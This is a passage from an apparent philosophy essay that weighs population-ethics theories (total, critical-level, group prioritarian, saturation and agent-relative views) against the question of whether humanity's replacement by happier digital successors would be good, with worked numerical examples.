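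The background population today is very different. Most of the beings that have lived on Earth were wild animals, and Mogensen thinks their average welfare may well have been negative. If it was −50, a human at 100 would count for 150, which is more than on the total view, but the ten successors would together count for 100,500. So the view favours making successors now, and once there are enough of them, it disfavours the remaining humans.

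### The Repugnant Conclusion is a different problem

Much of the interest in critical levels and variable value views comes from a different worry about the total view, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that for any large population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 have a total of one trillion, so the total view ranks two trillion people with a welfare of 1 above them. *Revisiting variable value population principles* says that such a theory "permits mass poverty to substitute for quality of life".

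The successors in the example are more numerous than the humans and a hundred times better off, so replacing humans with them doesn't trade quality for quantity. Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion because excellent lives shouldn't give way to drab ones can't object to the successors on the same grounds. The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by ranking populations by their average welfare, regardless of size, but the successors also have higher average welfare than the humans.

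The two problems overlap when the successors are tiny minds, each only slightly happy. On the total view, a million of them with a welfare of 1 each would outweigh our human by 1,000,000 to 100. With a critical level of 10, the human would count for 90 and the tiny minds for −9,000,000. Mogensen discusses a less extreme case from the economist Robin Hanson, who predicts an economy of emulated human minds in which copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. This future could be wonderful on the total view, but if each copy counts as a separate individual, a critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would make it a catastrophe. So a critical level can rule out replacement by some successors, but not by those with superb lives.

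Some philosophers and economists think a theory doesn't have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that it is true. He suspects that people who recoil from it are asking which world they would prefer to live in, or can't imagine how much good so many lives would contain. He also thinks that lives barely worth living may be much like ordinary ones. In *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics*, 29 economists and philosophers jointly make the more cautious claim that an adequate theory doesn't have to avoid it.

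Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and would also welcome blissful robots as our successors. Someone else could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject replacement, for instance by giving human welfare a very large weight in the total.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

The Repugnant Conclusion is hard to avoid because it follows from principles that look harmless. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, gives a short proof along these lines:

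1. Start with 100 people who each have a welfare of 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add 10,000 people with a welfare of 1. The original people gain and the new people have lives worth living, so this is no worse.
3. Bring everyone to a welfare of 2. The 100 people lose 99 each and the 10,000 gain 1 each, so total welfare rises and inequality disappears. This is no worse either.
4. Raise everyone to 3, which is clearly better.

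So a population of 10,100 people with a welfare of 3 is better than a population of 100 people with a welfare of 100. The same steps work however high the starting welfare is, as long as the second step adds enough people.

The usual way out is to reject the second step and say that adding people with mediocre lives can make things worse. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius set out to show that this doesn't solve the problem. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, argues that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of the following conditions, which all apply when other things are equal:

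- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight gain for one person is not better than raising enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- **Non-Elitism.** A slight gain for one of the best-off people is not better than larger gains for enough people who are worse off.
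- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of terrible lives that would never be a better addition than lives worth living, however many of the latter there were.
- **Weak Quality Addition.** For any existing population, some group of excellent lives would be at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

Thomas found a mistake in the proof and showed how to repair it. The repaired theorem needs a slightly stronger fifth condition, which says that the same terrible lives must serve as the example for every existing population.

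Each view in this section breaks at least one condition. The total and prioritarian views break the fifth, because enough barely good lives can outweigh anything. The average, variable value and critical-level views break the fourth. A cap of 100 breaks the first, because it ranks a population in which everyone has 10,000 no higher than one in which everyone has 200.

Some philosophers deny that all of Arrhenius's conditions are compelling. Knutsson objects that most of Arrhenius's theorems allow gains for happy people to make up for someone else's misery, which he considers immoral. Others adopt lexical views, on which enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. Baker acknowledges that such views can satisfy Arrhenius's conditions, but argues against them by appealing to intuitions about how good and bad lives can outweigh one another. A lexical view might keep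 humans from being ranked below vast numbers of tiny minds, but it would hardly keep them from being ranked below successors with better lives. If only the successors' lives counted as excellent, no number of human lives could match enough of them.

Parfit hoped that somebody would find a fully satisfactory theory, which he called Theory X, and people are still proposing candidates, including Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). But any candidate that ranks populations by welfare therefore has to give up either a condition on Arrhenius's list or an assumption behind his proof. People who hold lexical views, for example, reject the assumption that a finite series of slight changes can always lead from one level of welfare to another. Greaves notes that total utilitarians can escape all the known impossibility theorems by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives.

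The theorem also bears more directly on replacement through one of its conditions, Egalitarian Dominance. This is probably the least controversial condition on the list, and Thomas's summary shows that all six of Arrhenius's theorems use it. Yet it implies that, other things being equal, the world gets better if every human is replaced by one successor and the successors are all equally happy and happier than any human was. An opponent of replacement has to reject this condition or explain why other things are not equal when humanity disappears.

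### Why no curve for individuals can work

Every curve so far was bound to fail. If a curve f never falls as welfare rises, making someone happier never makes the world worse. Such a curve ranks the human above the ten successors only if f(100) is greater than 10 × f(10,000). But f(10,000) is at least as great as f(100). Both conditions can hold only if f(100) and f(10,000) are negative. So any such curve that favours the human also implies that it would be better if neither the human nor the successors existed.

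The curve could instead fall at high levels of welfare. If f(100) were 100 and f(10,000) were 5, the human would win by 100 to 50. But then making a human as happy as a successor would destroy most of the value of her life.

The curve uses only each life's welfare. A successor with a welfare of 100 gets the same value as a human with a welfare of 100, and the same would be true at 10,000 if a human could reach it. A formula that treats them differently needs more information, such as which group each being belongs to or how closely its life resembles other lives. A curve applied to the welfare of whole groups, or to clusters of similar lives, can use that information.

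## Giving diminishing value to groups and to similar lives

Hong's own proposal, which he calls group prioritarianism, applies a curve to the welfare of whole groups. Hong adds up the welfare within each group, applies a curve g to each total, and then adds the results:

V = g(total human welfare) + g(total successor welfare)

The curve is concave, which means it rises more and more slowly, like the square root. Once the successors together have an enormous amount of welfare, adding ten more successors raises V very little, and keeping one more human can raise it more.

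Hong supports this with judgements that have nothing to do with AI. If two equally well-off people are equally qualified for a job, and one of them belongs to a historically marginalised group, many people think it would do more good to hire that person. Or suppose that a new mall would give 1,000 humans one extra unit of welfare a year, but would destroy the habitat of 100 polar bears with a welfare of 5 each. The humans would gain twice as much as the bears would lose, yet many people would reject the mall. Group prioritarianism can account for both judgements without treating justice or biodiversity as valuable apart from welfare. This gives the theory some independent support, but not a lot, since someone might reject the mall simply because it would kill the bears, however well off bears are as a group.

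### How much humans would get

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and that each unit produces 1 unit of welfare if humans get it and k units if successors do. If humans get x units and the curve is the square root, then

V = √x + √(k × (100 − x))

V is highest when moving a little more to either group no longer raises it, which happens when 1/√x = √k/√(100 − x). Solving for x gives humans 100/(1 + k) units. The same method works for other curves.

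| Curve, where W is a group's total welfare | Humans' share of 100 units | If k = 1,000 | If k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √W | 100/(1 + k) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| log W | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| −1/W | 100√k/(1 + √k) | 97% | 99% |

Hong discusses the square root and the logarithm, and notes that 0.01% matches a guess by Shulman and Bostrom. With a logarithm, efficiency doesn't affect the split, because log(k × W) equals log k + log W and log k is a constant. Hong doesn't consider the curve in the last row, which has an exponent of 2, meaning that the value of another unit of welfare falls with the square of what the group already has. With this curve, humans get nearly everything, and their share grows as successors become more efficient, because the successors need fewer resources to do well.

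So the choice of curve decides almost everything, and judgements about jobs and polar bears don't tell us which curve to choose.

The square root protects humans only weakly. If the available resources could support ten billion humans, the best split would keep about ten million. If they could support only 100, as in Hong's sequence of replacements, the humans' share would not be enough for one person, and every replacement would still be an improvement, including the last. Even when the theory favours keeping some humans, the margin is narrow. With k at 1,000, the best split has a value of √100,100, and a world of successors alone has a value of √100,000. Wiping out humanity would be the better option if it made successors more than 0.1% more efficient.

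### Which groups count

If humans and successors belong to a single group, group prioritarianism ranks outcomes the same way as the total view. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Both theories favour replacement, so Hong needs a reason to treat humans and successors as two groups.

He suggests that a group matters when belonging to it helps to explain large differences in welfare. Being a successor would explain much of the difference in welfare between individuals, whereas having a surname that begins with K explains none of it. In a footnote, he adds that groups can matter even when they are equally well off. China's Cantonese speakers might deserve their own schools and news channels however well they are doing. Similarly, humans living among a large population of AIs with human-level welfare might deserve their own schools and planets they can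 live on.

The group of everyone who has exactly as much welfare as Bob is an awkward case. Membership perfectly explains its members' welfare, but nobody thinks we should give them priority as a group. Hong replies that we can't work out which groups matter without consulting our judgements about who should get what. He compares this to David Lewis's theory of statements such as "if A had happened, B would have happened". Lewis explained them in terms of similar possible worlds, but we have to decide which worlds are similar partly by asking which of these statements seem true. This is a respectable method, but it won't persuade anyone who accepts replacement. They can judge the same split of resources to be wasteful and conclude that humans and successors are not separate groups in the relevant sense.

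Humans' share also depends on the number of groups. With a logarithm, every group gets an equal share, so if engineers made 99 different kinds of successor, humans would get 1%. Hong considers the case where each new successor forms its own group, and answers that we couldn't bring this about because we would have to treat each of them in a completely different way socially. That may be right for individuals, but 99 kinds of successor seem easy enough to make if digital minds can differ as widely as Shulman and Bostrom expect.

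Splitting a group can also appear to improve the world. Suppose a group has a total welfare of 1,000, half of it belonging to bald people. If a group's value is the square root of its total welfare, this group counts for about 31.6. Now suppose the others mistreat the bald members until they form a separate group, and the bald members' total welfare falls from 500 to 450. The two groups then count for 21.2 + 22.4, or about 43.6. Hong agrees that this is absurd. He proposes the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, which makes populations containing different groups incomparable, so the mistreatment does not make the world better.

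But the mistreatment doesn't make the world worse either, which Hong admits is unsavoury. Under a weaker principle, effects on groups would be one kind of value and total welfare another, so the mistreatment would be bad because it lowers total welfare. However, counting total welfare separately might also favour replacement. Hong therefore chooses the strong principle "in the interests of humanity". Hong is candid about this reason, but it fails the fourth test, which requires support beyond the wish to avoid the conclusion.

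The strong principle does have an advantage over the person-affecting views, which stop protecting humanity once successors exist. The principle gives us no reason to create successors, because a future with only humans is incomparable with any future that includes successors. And if we create them anyway, letting humanity die out is worse than sharing with them. We can compare these two futures because humanity already exists, so both contain the same two groups. However, the principle doesn't imply that replacing humanity is worse than never creating successors.

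### Past welfare and neglected masses

This comparison treats humanity as a group that still counts after all its members have died, so its past welfare counts too. Hong imagines a world divided into Egyptians and everyone else, where we can give a chocolate bar either to Asim, an Egyptian, or to Brandon, who is equally well off but not Egyptian. If ancient Egypt had a golden age, the theory implies that we should give the bar to Brandon. Hong considers this acceptable because reparations also depend on history, and because the theory never implies that a group's continued existence makes things worse.

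It is less favourable to humans who are competing with successors that have no past. Suppose that past human lives add up to 20 units of welfare on the scale used above. Under the logarithm, living and future humans then get 40 units of resources instead of 50, and they get nothing if past lives add up to 100 units or more. This would matter much less if civilisation spread through space, because the resources still to come would far exceed everything humans have used so far.

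Hong takes another case, Neglect the Masses, more seriously. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and The Masses are a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in The Masses or add one more royal whose life is just okay. If the curve is concave enough and The Masses are numerous enough, we should add the royal.

This problem arises for strongly concave curves, like the one that gives humans 97%, but not for the milder curves that Hong discusses. Suppose there are five royals with a welfare of 100 each and ten million others with a welfare of 0.01 each. If a group's value is −1/W, where W is its total welfare, adding a royal with a welfare of 10 is worth nearly eight times as much as doubling everyone else's welfare. With a logarithm, doubling a group's welfare is always worth log 2, so adding the royal would be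 worth more only if it more than doubled the royals' total welfare.

Hong offers two replies. We could use Hurka's variable value view to calculate each group's welfare, so that a huge number of drab lives would no longer add up to a large total. Or we could accept the result. Humans are The Masses compared with successors but The Few compared with insects, and a theory that always favoured The Masses might give all our resources to insects. Hong thinks his theory is a reasonable middle position between favouring The Few and favouring The Masses.

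### The saturation view

We would not need to draw boundaries between groups if the value of a life depended on how many similar lives there were. The saturation view, which the philosopher William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney, works roughly like this. Forethought, a research organisation, published a draft on it in April 2026.

The case for giving similar lives diminishing value starts from an objection to monoculture. On the total view, the best use of fixed resources is to find the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and copy it as many times as possible. MacAskill describes two worlds with the same population. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two people are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but any theory that ranks worlds only by welfare levels implies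 the opposite. Suppose everyone in Variety were raised to the level of the best-off person, with nothing else about them changed. This would be an improvement, since some people would gain and nobody would lose. The resulting world would have exactly the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so the theory must rank those two equally and therefore rank Homogeneity above Variety.

An opponent of replacement could appeal to the value of variety to answer the argument from Arrhenius's Egalitarian Dominance condition. The condition applies only when other things are equal, and if variety has value, other things are not equal when a whole kind of life disappears.

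MacAskill's most persuasive argument for the value of variety concerns a single life. Suppose you could live for an extraordinarily long time, either repeating the best possible experience over and over or having many different wonderful ones. Most people would choose the different ones, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. A commenter on Forethought's summary of the view suspects that we can't really imagine this guarantee and still count boredom against the repeated experience. Another reader, on Forethought's newsletter, points out that the copies in Homogeneity could not have the friendships they think they have, because the best-off person's friends were other people from Variety, who don't exist in Homogeneity. The copies' lives would then be worse on any theory that values real friendship. Either suggestion could explain why Homogeneity seems bad even if variety has no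 value of its own.

To make the view precise, MacAskill imagines a landscape of all the types of experience there could be, with similar types close together. How much welfare an experience has is not part of its type. Each experience sheds its welfare on its own location and, more weakly, on nearby ones. The amount of welfare reaching a location s is its intensity:

I(s) = Σ wᵢ × σ(tᵢ, s)

Here wᵢ is the welfare of experience i and tᵢ is its type. The factor σ is 1 at the experience's own location and falls to 0 beyond a certain distance. A concave curve φ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, then converts intensity into value:

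V = ∫ C(s) × φ(I₊(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) × φ(I₋(s)) ds

C(s) is the most value available at location s. The first integral covers good experiences and the second covers bad ones. Because φ never reaches 1 and the values of C(s) add up to a finite total, there is a limit to how good or bad any world can be.

In a simplified version with nine locations, MacAskill uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives half the available value, 3 gives three quarters, and 99 gives 99%. Each high-welfare experience also adds intensity to neighbouring locations, but copies of a single type can never raise the total above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

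The view also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if, as MacAskill assumes, barely good experiences can light only a small part of the landscape. A world that contained nothing else would then have too little variety to outrank an excellent one. A commenter called this assumption an ad hoc patch. MacAskill grants that one defence is simply that it gives plausible results, but he also argues that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, have no barely good version.

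### Copies and digital minds

In the version MacAskill prefers, a second copy of a blissful mind would be worth almost as much as the first, because φ is close to a straight line until a huge number of similar experiences exist. It might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas for φ to get halfway to its limit.

This feature, which he calls soft saturation, makes the view easier to believe but much less useful for protecting humanity. Replacing ten billion humans with efficient successors would leave every part of the landscape far below its limit. At that scale, the view ranks outcomes almost exactly as the total view does, so it would favour the successors. An additional successor would be worth less than a human only after the successors had multiplied enormously.

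Alice Blair defended a related idea in a 2025 essay, *Sublinear utility in population and other uncommon utilitarianism*. Blair would pay for a computer to run a happy simulation of Blair, but not for a second computer to run exactly the same computation. If the second simulation differed slightly, perhaps by preferring yellow shirts to blue ones, Blair would pay something for it, and more if the differences were greater. So an exact copy is worth much less to Blair than it is to MacAskill. Hendrycks's *Eigenism* (2026) cites the essay and also includes a penalty for redundancy.

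Blair also thinks the value of additional humans rises faster than their number at first, because a conversation takes two people and a civilisation like ours takes billions. It levels off only when people are already living most of the worthwhile kinds of human life, which Blair doesn't expect until the population is in the quintillions or beyond. Shrimp would reach this point much sooner, since their minds are small and probably much alike. Posthuman successors with far larger minds than ours would have more room for variety and would presumably reach it later, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use the idea against replacement.

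Copying also creates what MacAskill considers the strongest objection to his view. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, once there is enough suffering of some kind, more of it hardly matters. Someone who had already made an astronomical number of digital minds in similar agony could add a trillion more while making the outcome almost no worse, and a single new kind of barely positive pleasure could outweigh the addition. MacAskill calls this the problem of cheap suffering. Adding up suffering without a limit would avoid the problem, but because happiness would still have a limit, a minuscule chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certainty of utopia. MacAskill instead suggests setting the limit for suffering so high that only astronomical numbers of near-copies could approach it, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

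### Variety that benefits nobody

Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answered that his claim is about "the pattern of value in the world", not about how each person fares.

*The Reified Referent*, an essay on this exchange, tests the answer with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one of them gets a foot massage and the other eats a wonderful meal. In a second world, both eat the meal. Each person has the same welfare in both worlds, yet the saturation view ranks the world with the massage higher. The essay concludes that the view adds an imaginary spectator who would be bored by two identical meals.

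One might reply that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either. The essay's answer is that a sum at least counts only what somebody feels. That is a fair point about the sealed rooms, where the same two people exist in both worlds. But supporters of replacement can't insist that every improvement benefit someone, because swapping a human for ten new successors doesn't benefit anyone who would otherwise have existed. They can consistently claim only that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people with the same welfare.

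A reader of Forethought's newsletter also objects that giving one person an M&M could be better than giving perfect bliss to any number of people whose lives are not worth living, if that kind of bliss is already common and nobody has ever tasted anything like an M&M. The limit on value does imply this when bliss is common enough, but with soft saturation, bliss would have to be extraordinarily common.

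### Would variety keep humans around?

Shiller considers the objection that we should preserve humans for the sake of diversity, as we preserve gorillas and blue whales, even if other beings could have better lives. He agrees that something of value would be lost if identical artificial creatures used all the Earth's resources. But he thinks the same resources could support successors more varied than humans, who have similar bodies, minds and goals.

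We can use the saturation view to test how strong this reply is. Suppose that humans fill one region of the landscape and each kind of successor fills its own. The value of each region follows the curve x/(x + 1), which has a limit of 1. There are 100 units of resources, and successors are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. The best split of resources then depends on how many kinds of successor we could make.

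| Kinds of successor | Humans' share of resources |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | none |

If there is only one kind of successor, additional lives of that kind soon add little value, and most of the resources are better spent on humans. But if there are 10,000 kinds, successors can always add value in another region with fewer resources than humans would need to add as much in theirs. A different curve would change the numbers, but valuing variety clearly favours humans only when successors are fairly uniform.

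Humans might not even have their own region to themselves. In MacAskill's preferred version, a type is a kind of experience, and an artificial mind might fall in love or enjoy a bicycle ride in just the way a human does. If successors could have these experiences using a thousandth of the resources, they could fill the human region as well as their own. The view would then protect humanlike experiences but allow humans to disappear. Someone could reply that an experience's type depends partly on biological birth or having a human body, but we would need a reason to think these differences matter when the experience feels the same.

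The case for keeping humans could also depend on distant aliens, because more human lives add less value if many aliens already have lives like ours. MacAskill expects that small populations will rarely overlap like this, because each experience covers only a tiny part of the landscape. But as a commenter on Forethought's summary pointed out, we probably can't find out what distant aliens experience.

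One of Shiller's three other replies is to those who value natural diversity more than artificial diversity. He answers that humans have greatly damaged nature, and that successors could live on some of the Earth's resources and let the rest return to the wild. This seems right but incomplete, because humans are themselves a natural species.

He also suggests that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of diversity. He notes that we can value disabled people's place in the world without being permitted to cause disabilities. This comparison is weaker, because causing a disability can harm someone who already exists, whereas a human child with a happy life would not have been better off if its parents had made a successor instead.

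Diminishing value partly supports Shiller's last reply, that a token number of humans would be enough, since each additional member of a kind adds less value than the one before. Blair's point about conversations and civilisations counts against that reply. A few villages could preserve the species, but they couldn't support universities, orchestras or thousands of living languages. If those are part of the variety worth keeping, we would need a human population of millions or billions, unless successors could sustain them.

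## Special obligations to one's own group

A father who pulls his own daughter out of a river before he helps a stranger's daughter usually thinks he owes her something he doesn't owe the other girl. He doesn't usually think his daughter's life is worth more or adds more variety to the world, and he would expect the other girl's father to have the opposite priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts such duties with duties we have to all persons simply as persons. Its examples of special obligations include duties to friends, relatives, colleagues, fellow citizens and people we have made promises to.

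If being human is a relationship of this kind, humans could put one another first without claiming that human welfare matters more from every standpoint. The weights in the formula would then depend on the agent:

Vₐ = Σ mₐ(i) · wᵢ

Here mₐ(i) is the weight that agent a gives to the welfare of being i. In Hong's sequence, a human who gives fellow humans a weight above 1,000 counts each replacement as a loss, while a successor who gives fellow successors the same weight counts it as a larger gain than before.

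Following Thomas Nagel, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains that a reason of this sort contains a "free-agent variable". For example, in "there is a reason for any agent to promote her own happiness", "her" refers to a different person for each agent.

### Broad's self-referential altruism

The English philosopher Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, defended the coherence of agent-relative duties. He starts with a theory he calls neutralism, on which everyone's basic duty is to maximise the balance of good over bad experiences among all conscious beings, present and future. This is close to total utilitarianism. Under neutralism everyone has the same ultimate goal, whereas under egoism each person has a different one, their own good.

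G. E. Moore argued that egoism contradicts itself, since each person's good can't be the only good. Broad answers that an egoist needn't claim that his own good is the only good. He can admit that someone else's pleasure is as good as his own and deny only that he has a duty to produce it. Similarly, a human who puts humans first can agree that a successor's bliss is as good as a human's and still deny that she has the same duty to bring it about.

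Broad thought that common sense rejects both neutralism and egoism in favour of what he called self-referential altruism. On this view, we have the strongest duties to our parents, our children, people we love, and people who have made some sacrifice to help us, and the weakest to beings whose only connection with us is that they are sentient too. Belonging to a group also creates duties, whether we were born into it, as with a family or a country, or joined it later, as with a church or a trade union.

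He also explains, without multiplying anyone's welfare, what it means for one duty to be more urgent than another. My duty to Ann is more urgent than my duty to Bob if I should secure a certain minimum for Ann before considering Bob at all, and a higher minimum makes the duty more urgent.

Suppose that humans control 100 units of resources and need 30 of them to live decently. If every unit does as much good as the last, then under a fixed weight, all 100 go to one side or the other. On Broad's account, humans first secure their 30 units, however efficiently successors could have used them, and only the other 70 are open to comparison. However, Broad does not explain how to set the minimum. If it had to cover as many human children as anybody wanted, it might take up all 100 units.

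In a later essay, *Self and others*, Broad (1971) offered neutralists a way to explain why their theory seems wrong to most people. If some societies taught their members to make sacrifices for the group, and others taught them to make sacrifices for anyone at all, the second kind would probably lose in a long period of conflict. The survivors would then find limited altruism obvious whether or not it was true. Broad concluded that the conflict between neutralism and common sense is not a conclusive objection to neutralism.

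Broad's explanation weakens the appeal to common sense, though it doesn't show that special obligations are illusions. It also fits loyalty to a tribe or nation better than loyalty to humanity as a whole, because the societies he describes were competing with other human societies, and the winners would have learned to favour their own side against other humans.

### Scheffler's permission to favour one's own projects

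A weaker modification permits people to favour their own concerns without requiring them to. Scheffler (1994) developed the idea in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982. He was responding to Bernard Williams, who had objected that a utilitarian must abandon the projects he has built his life around whenever doing so would produce more utility overall. Scheffler points out that almost any moral theory would require this if the stakes were high enough. He thinks the real problem is that utilitarianism requires people to devote themselves to what they love in strict proportion to its value for the world, although nobody comes to love things in that way.

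He therefore proposes an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets each person give their own interests a certain number of times more weight than other people's. They may choose a worse outcome as long as the good they fail to do is no more than that number times the sacrifice they avoid. If the number is 10, a woman who would have to give up 1 unit of welfare to improve the total may refuse when the improvement is 10 units or less, but not when it is 11.

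In Hong's sequence, the resources that give one human 1 unit of welfare could instead raise total welfare by 999 units. The woman would have to hand them over unless the multiplier in Scheffler's prerogative was at least 999. Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never demand them, however much is at stake. If giving up her life is such a sacrifice, she could refuse no matter how efficient the successors became. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* also departs from Scheffler's fixed proportion by proposing a prerogative on which the strength of a reason is not proportional to the values and costs involved.

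But even an unlimited permission would protect humanity poorly, because on Scheffler's view it is always permissible to produce the best outcome. He rejects rules that would sometimes forbid this, since he doubts anyone has found a good rationale for them. So each human may decline to help with replacement, but an engineer who believes replacement is best may go ahead with it, and one such engineer might be enough to bring it about. Even an engineer who didn't think replacement was best could appeal to the prerogative if building successors was his life's project.

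A duty to favour humans would rule this out, but only if we have such a duty to people we have never met.

### Is being human a relationship of the right sort?

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans count. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, a preference she describes as biologically hardwired and compares to her preference for her family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she thinks those who welcome AI successors ask her to ignore this preference altogether.

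A commenter replied that he also has a hardwired preference for defeating and hurting people who oppose him, but works hard to overcome it. So we need some reason to endorse a preference besides simply having it. Panickssery's comparison could supply one if humanity resembles a family in the ways that give relatives obligations to each other.

Special obligations seem to depend more on a shared life and mutual love than on shared ancestry. Parents owe an adopted child as much as they would owe a biological one. A man who discovers at fifty that he has a half-brother hardly owes him what he owes the sister he grew up with. Most humans are strangers to one another, and some people might eventually share a life and mutual love with an artificial mind.

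Broad's other grounds for special duties are benefits received and membership. Everybody alive has benefited from the people who invented farming, writing and vaccines. That may well create a debt, but most of those people are dead, and successors who learned from the human record would be in debt to them too. Membership is a closer comparison, because fellow citizens are mostly strangers and many people still think they owe one another more than they owe foreigners. But citizens also pay taxes to the same government and live under the same laws, and so would digital minds if they became citizens, as in the basic income example.

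Even if humans have special obligations to one another, these are probably not strong enough to block replacement. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, notes that a parent should save their own child from a harm rather than save a stranger from a *somewhat* greater harm, but shouldn't save their child from a cut or bruise when they could save a stranger's life. If a parent's duty is limited in this way, it's hard to see how a duty to an unknown human on the other side of the world could carry a weight of more than 1,000.

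A defender might answer that our loyalties are stronger when lives are at stake. Few people would condemn a mother for rescuing her own child instead of ten strangers, and many would forgive her even if there were far more strangers. This is a reasonable reply when replacement means killing people or depriving them of what they need to live. It doesn't help much if humanity is replaced because people have fewer and fewer children, since a human who is never born has no relationship with anyone.

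The obligation could instead be to humanity as a group. Speakers of a dying language might feel that they owe it to their community to teach the language to their children, although no unborn child has a claim to be taught it. Many people seem to feel a similar obligation to humanity. But this obligation would probably not bind everyone, since we usually think that the members of a group may let the group end if they all agree.

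Panickssery accepts very gradual change in humans if each generation descends from the one before and the earlier generation endorses the later one, such as chimpanzee-like ancestors turning into humans. She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. She might even accept a perfectly faithful simulation in which her family and their descendants lived at great speed.

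This avoids the sudden drop that a species weight creates when edited descendants cease to be human, but it makes the boundary less clear. In Shiller's peaceful version of replacement, humans raise artificial offspring and may love them as much as they would have loved grandchildren. Panickssery would probably put these offspring in the same category as llamas, since they would have no biological ancestors. But they would qualify as descendants if what counts is that each generation raises the next and is glad to be followed by it.

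### How group loyalty can defeat itself

In Parfit's example of two parents, both parents' children are worse off when each parent helps their own. The same can happen with humans and their artificial successors. Suppose each group can use its resources to give its own members 5 units of welfare or the other group's members 10.

| | Successors help successors | Successors help humans |
|---|---|---|
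| **Humans help humans** | 5 for each group | humans 15, successors 0 |
| **Humans help successors** | humans 0, successors 15 | 10 for each group |

If humans give their own welfare a weight of m, they value helping humans at 5m and helping successors at 10, whatever the successors do. They will therefore help their own group whenever m is greater than 2. If successors also give their own group a weight above 2, each group gets 5, whereas two groups of total utilitarians would help each other and get 10 each.

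Parfit thinks such cases are common. A fisherman who catches less in overfished waters leaves his own children slightly hungrier, but if no fisherman catches less, all their children go much hungrier. Governments that each give priority to their own citizens can likewise make all citizens worse off.

Parfit rejects the reply that these results are unfortunate but everyone has at least done their duty, because it assumes the theory is right about what their duty is. The theory gives parents the aim of protecting their children because it matters what happens to the children. If everyone follows the theory perfectly and all the children suffer as a result, the theory has failed by its own standard.

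As a repair, he proposes that when giving priority to our own would be worse for everyone's own, we should ideally all stop doing so. If only some people will cooperate, each should still join in as long as enough others do. Suppose six groups can each give either 5 units to their own members or 2 units to each of the other five groups. If all six help the others, each gets 10. If only four do, each of the four gets 6, which is still more than the 5 they would get if nobody cooperated. If only three do, each of the three gets 4. So a group should help the others if it expects at least three of them to do the same.

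Parfit's repair requires cooperation only when it benefits the members of both groups. In Hong's sequence, humans who give up their resources get nothing back, so their loyalty to one another isn't self-defeating there. Humans can therefore accept the repair, trade with successors whenever both sides gain, and still refuse to be replaced.

Parfit's rule is hard to express as a weighted sum, though. With m at 3, humans value mutual help at 3 × 10 + 10, or 40. They value keeping their own resources while successors help them at 3 × 15, or 45, so if they simply maximise Vₐ, they will keep their resources. Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, solves this by changing the ranking so that, in dilemmas of this kind, each agent ranks the outcome in which everybody cooperates above every outcome in which they don't. The ranking then depends on who has cooperated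 as well as on how much welfare each group has.

This repair might look designed just for the cases that cause trouble. Hammerton replies that many agent-relative theories already contain many different principles, so adding another isn't a special problem. He also cites Parfit's claim that moral theorists often mistakenly judge acts one at a time and ignore what people do together. This second reply is better because it gives a reason for the repair that doesn't depend on the trouble it removes. Several other philosophers think common-sense morality needs no repair because it already contains rules that prevent it from defeating itself.

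Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that self-defeat alone is not a reason to reject a theory of what we ought to do, all things considered. We can judge an act by comparing it with the agent's other options, or by asking whether it belongs to the best pattern of acts for everybody. He argues that only the first kind of judgement can guide an agent, because only it takes account of everything the agent knows, including which choices will be freely made at other points. He adds that people who expect to meet again usually have good reason to cooperate anyway, because they can reward help and punish selfishness. If humans and successors faced the choice in the table every year, each group could make its help conditional on the other's. But this would protect humans only as long as successors wanted something from them.

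Fullhart allows that morality in particular might have to meet a stricter standard, since Parfit sees it as answering the question of how we should all act. In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, Budolfson disagrees with Parfit even about morality.

Parfit makes an exception for love. Suppose two parents each have four children in mortal danger, and each parent can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. If both save their own, two children live, and if both save the other's, six do. Parfit thinks that loving parents may be unable to save the other's children instead of their own, and that it is better on the whole for parents to love their children this much. But he thinks governments should be able to set aside their priority for their own citizens when this would be better for all their citizens.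 An agreement between humanity and its successors would be more like an agreement between governments.

### What makers owe to what they make

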